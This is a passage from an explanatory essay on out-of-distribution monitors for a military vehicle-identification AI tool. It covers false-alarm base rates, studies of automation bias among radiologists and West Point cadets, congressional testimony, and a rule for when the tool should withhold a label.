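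Extra assumptions can make detection possible. If every foreign input lies more than a known distance τ from every familiar one, a detector can accept any input within τ of a training image and reject the rest. It never accepts a foreign input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. If the familiar inputs also fit inside a region of known size, developers can calculate in advance how many images they need.

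Photographs probably differ greatly from radar patches, which fits the perfect score in the radar test. Snow creates no such clear difference from the tested conditions, because it ranges from a light dusting to deep cover. Camouflage and decoys are meant to remove the difference.

These theorems concern guarantees, and a detector without one may still be useful in a particular place. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods do reasonably well because real data are often better behaved than the worst case. But Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that detectors based on a classifier's uncertainty mistake uncertainty for being OOD, and that detectors based on distance in the model's internal representation make the same mistake with distance. A model may be unsure about a tank half hidden by trees even though it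 was trained on many such tanks, and it may be unable to distinguish a launcher that is not among its classes from a tank. In their analysis, larger models and more training data do not remove this mismatch.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of the vehicle tool's patches are OOD, and a monitor catches 95 per cent of those but also flags 5 per cent of the familiar ones. Out of 10,000 patches:

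- 100 are OOD, and the monitor flags 95 of them.
- 9,900 are familiar, and the monitor flags 495 of them.

Of the 590 alarms the officer sees, 95 (about 16 per cent) are correct. If it takes two minutes to compare each flagged patch with drone video, checking them all takes almost 20 hours. Even some checks of the 95 correct alarms are wasted, because the model may have labelled those patches correctly anyway.

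The proportion depends heavily on how common the unfamiliar condition is:

| Share of patches that are OOD (per cent) | Alarms per 10,000 patches | Alarms that are right (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 509 | 2 |
| 1 | 590 | 16 |
| 10 | 1,400 | 68 |
| 60 | 5,900 | 97 |

In the last row, which might represent a winter deployment, nearly all the alarms are correct, but the monitor flags more than half of the tool's outputs.

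An officer who finds that five out of six alarms are false will probably start to dismiss them. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, describe a similar problem with a hypothetical air traffic control aid whose advice is hard to understand. After repeated trouble, controllers may ignore the aid or follow its advice without understanding it. This argument is not based on an experiment, but either reaction would defeat the purpose of a monitor.

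Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but more OOD patches go undetected. For half the alarms to be correct in the 1 per cent case, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent without losing any detections.

For lasting conditions, counting alarms over a whole flight may work better. The same monitor would flag about five patches in 100 on an ordinary day and about 95 in 100 over snow, so a single warning triggered at, say, 30 alarms per 100 patches would easily separate the two. Patches from one flight resemble each other, so the ordinary count would vary more than it would if they were independent, but the difference is large. This method would not help detect a single unfamiliar launcher among 99 ordinary lorries.

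### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. People may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the software gave no alert. A monitor can worsen the second problem, because an officer may take the lack of an alert as confirmation that the label is sound.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

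| Experience of radiologist | Correct ratings, right suggestion (per cent) | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

The radiologists could see the image throughout, but even the most experienced got fewer than half the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often, so these percentages do not predict error rates in a clinic, let alone in a targeting cell. The order of events is still suggestive, because the radiologists saw a run of correct suggestions before the wrong ones, much as the vehicle tool's operators would see a summer of reliable labels before the first snow.

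The main military evidence suggests the opposite. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from several countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

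In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough detail to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer about half as often as the public. They did so in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjustment for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

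Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That figure is probably too high, because the 516 cadet trials are close to the number expected if the count includes every easier round with AI advice. In many of those rounds, a cadet would already have given the right answer and had nothing to change. Rejecting good advice is still dangerous. The paper gives the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew, by the paper's account, overrode a combat system that had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian.

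The cadets may have done better because of their training, but the experiment can't prove it because they were also tested three years after the public, when AI was more familiar. They changed their answers almost twice as often for advisers described as extensively tested "under these conditions" as for advisers still in testing. That is sensible if the description is true, but it would be false for the vehicle tool in January, and the certificate would mislead a cadet who trusted it.

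### Time and information

The cadets saw a picture that showed the answer and made their own identification before they saw the advice. An officer who sees only a map symbol and "tank, 94 per cent" has no picture from which to make one. Officers dismissed several of the earlier nuclear false alarms after checking the original sensor data, which fits the same pattern. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had about a minute to decide, and what their display showed was consistent with the wrong classification.

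Fatigue makes people worse at judging their own answers. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, an experiment on detecting undersea threats, participants relied on automatic cues to a reasonable degree. The cues brought no improvement while participants were alert, but with them detection did not decline as participants tired. Fatigue still made participants more confident in their false alarms.

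In September 2026, witnesses raised these limits before the US Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," according to Navy Times. She doubted that someone supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and step in before it did harm. She also said AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. She wanted tests to include realistic time pressure and check whether operators can interrupt the system.

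The testimony contained no measurements of how often officers miss errors. Testers could measure this in exercises with deliberately mislabelled patches, and could compare officers who see only the map symbol with those who also see the patch or drone video. Another witness, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called for reviews after operations to check whether AI-assisted systems had identified targets correctly. Such reviews could also reveal errors that both the monitor and the officer missed, if investigators include strikes that seemed to go well.

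### What to do after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the crew knows what to do next. Hodge and colleagues recommend planning the response before deployment, including the immediate action, how to judge the alarm's importance and how to correct the cause.

The right action depends on what triggered the alarm. If the aircraft viewed a road at 60 degrees, it can fly past again at 40. If a patch shows an unfamiliar vehicle, the tool can display "unknown" and send the patch to an analyst. If snow triggers alarms for most of a flight, the cell can switch to manual analysis or use another sensor, such as a drone's camera. The second sensor must not have the same weakness as the first, since falling snow that hides a vehicle from a visible-light camera may also hide it from an infrared one.

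Meanwhile the tool can keep processing patches without showing its labels to the officer. Once analysts have labelled a random sample of those patches, developers can use some of it for retraining and testers can keep the rest for a new test. This supports the monitoring that DoD already requires after fielding. If the developers retrain the model, they must reset the monitor, because its distances and threshold come from the old model's internal responses.

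A system that abstains may withhold a correct answer, and in combat that can lead to deaths. The closest published figures are from the landing study, in which the three monitors together discarded 39 per cent of the software's correct answers. No comparable figures for combat seem to be public.

A simple rule shows how the choice depends on the mission. Let p be the probability that a flagged label is wrong, L the harm from acting on a wrong label, and M the harm from losing a right one. Withholding the label does less harm if

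p × L > (1 − p) × M, which means p > M / (L + M).

For the vehicle tool, a wrong label might lead to an attack on civilians, while a lost label might only delay an attack on a tank. If L is nine times M, the tool should withhold any label with more than a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. In the radar test, 22 to 48 per cent of the flagged labels on low-angle measured images were wrong, well above that limit. For a battery under missile attack, a lost label could do more harm than a wrong one. If M is nine times L, the system should withhold only labels with more than a 90 per cent chance of being wrong.

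When the tool withholds a label, somebody will usually make the identification another way, although the rule is written as if the crew would have nothing. Commanders therefore also need to know how often that other method fails in the same weather. An enemy who learns that the tool abstains in smoke can light fires to make it abstain. Testers could look for this weakness before fielding by letting the specialists who play the enemy try to trigger the monitor.
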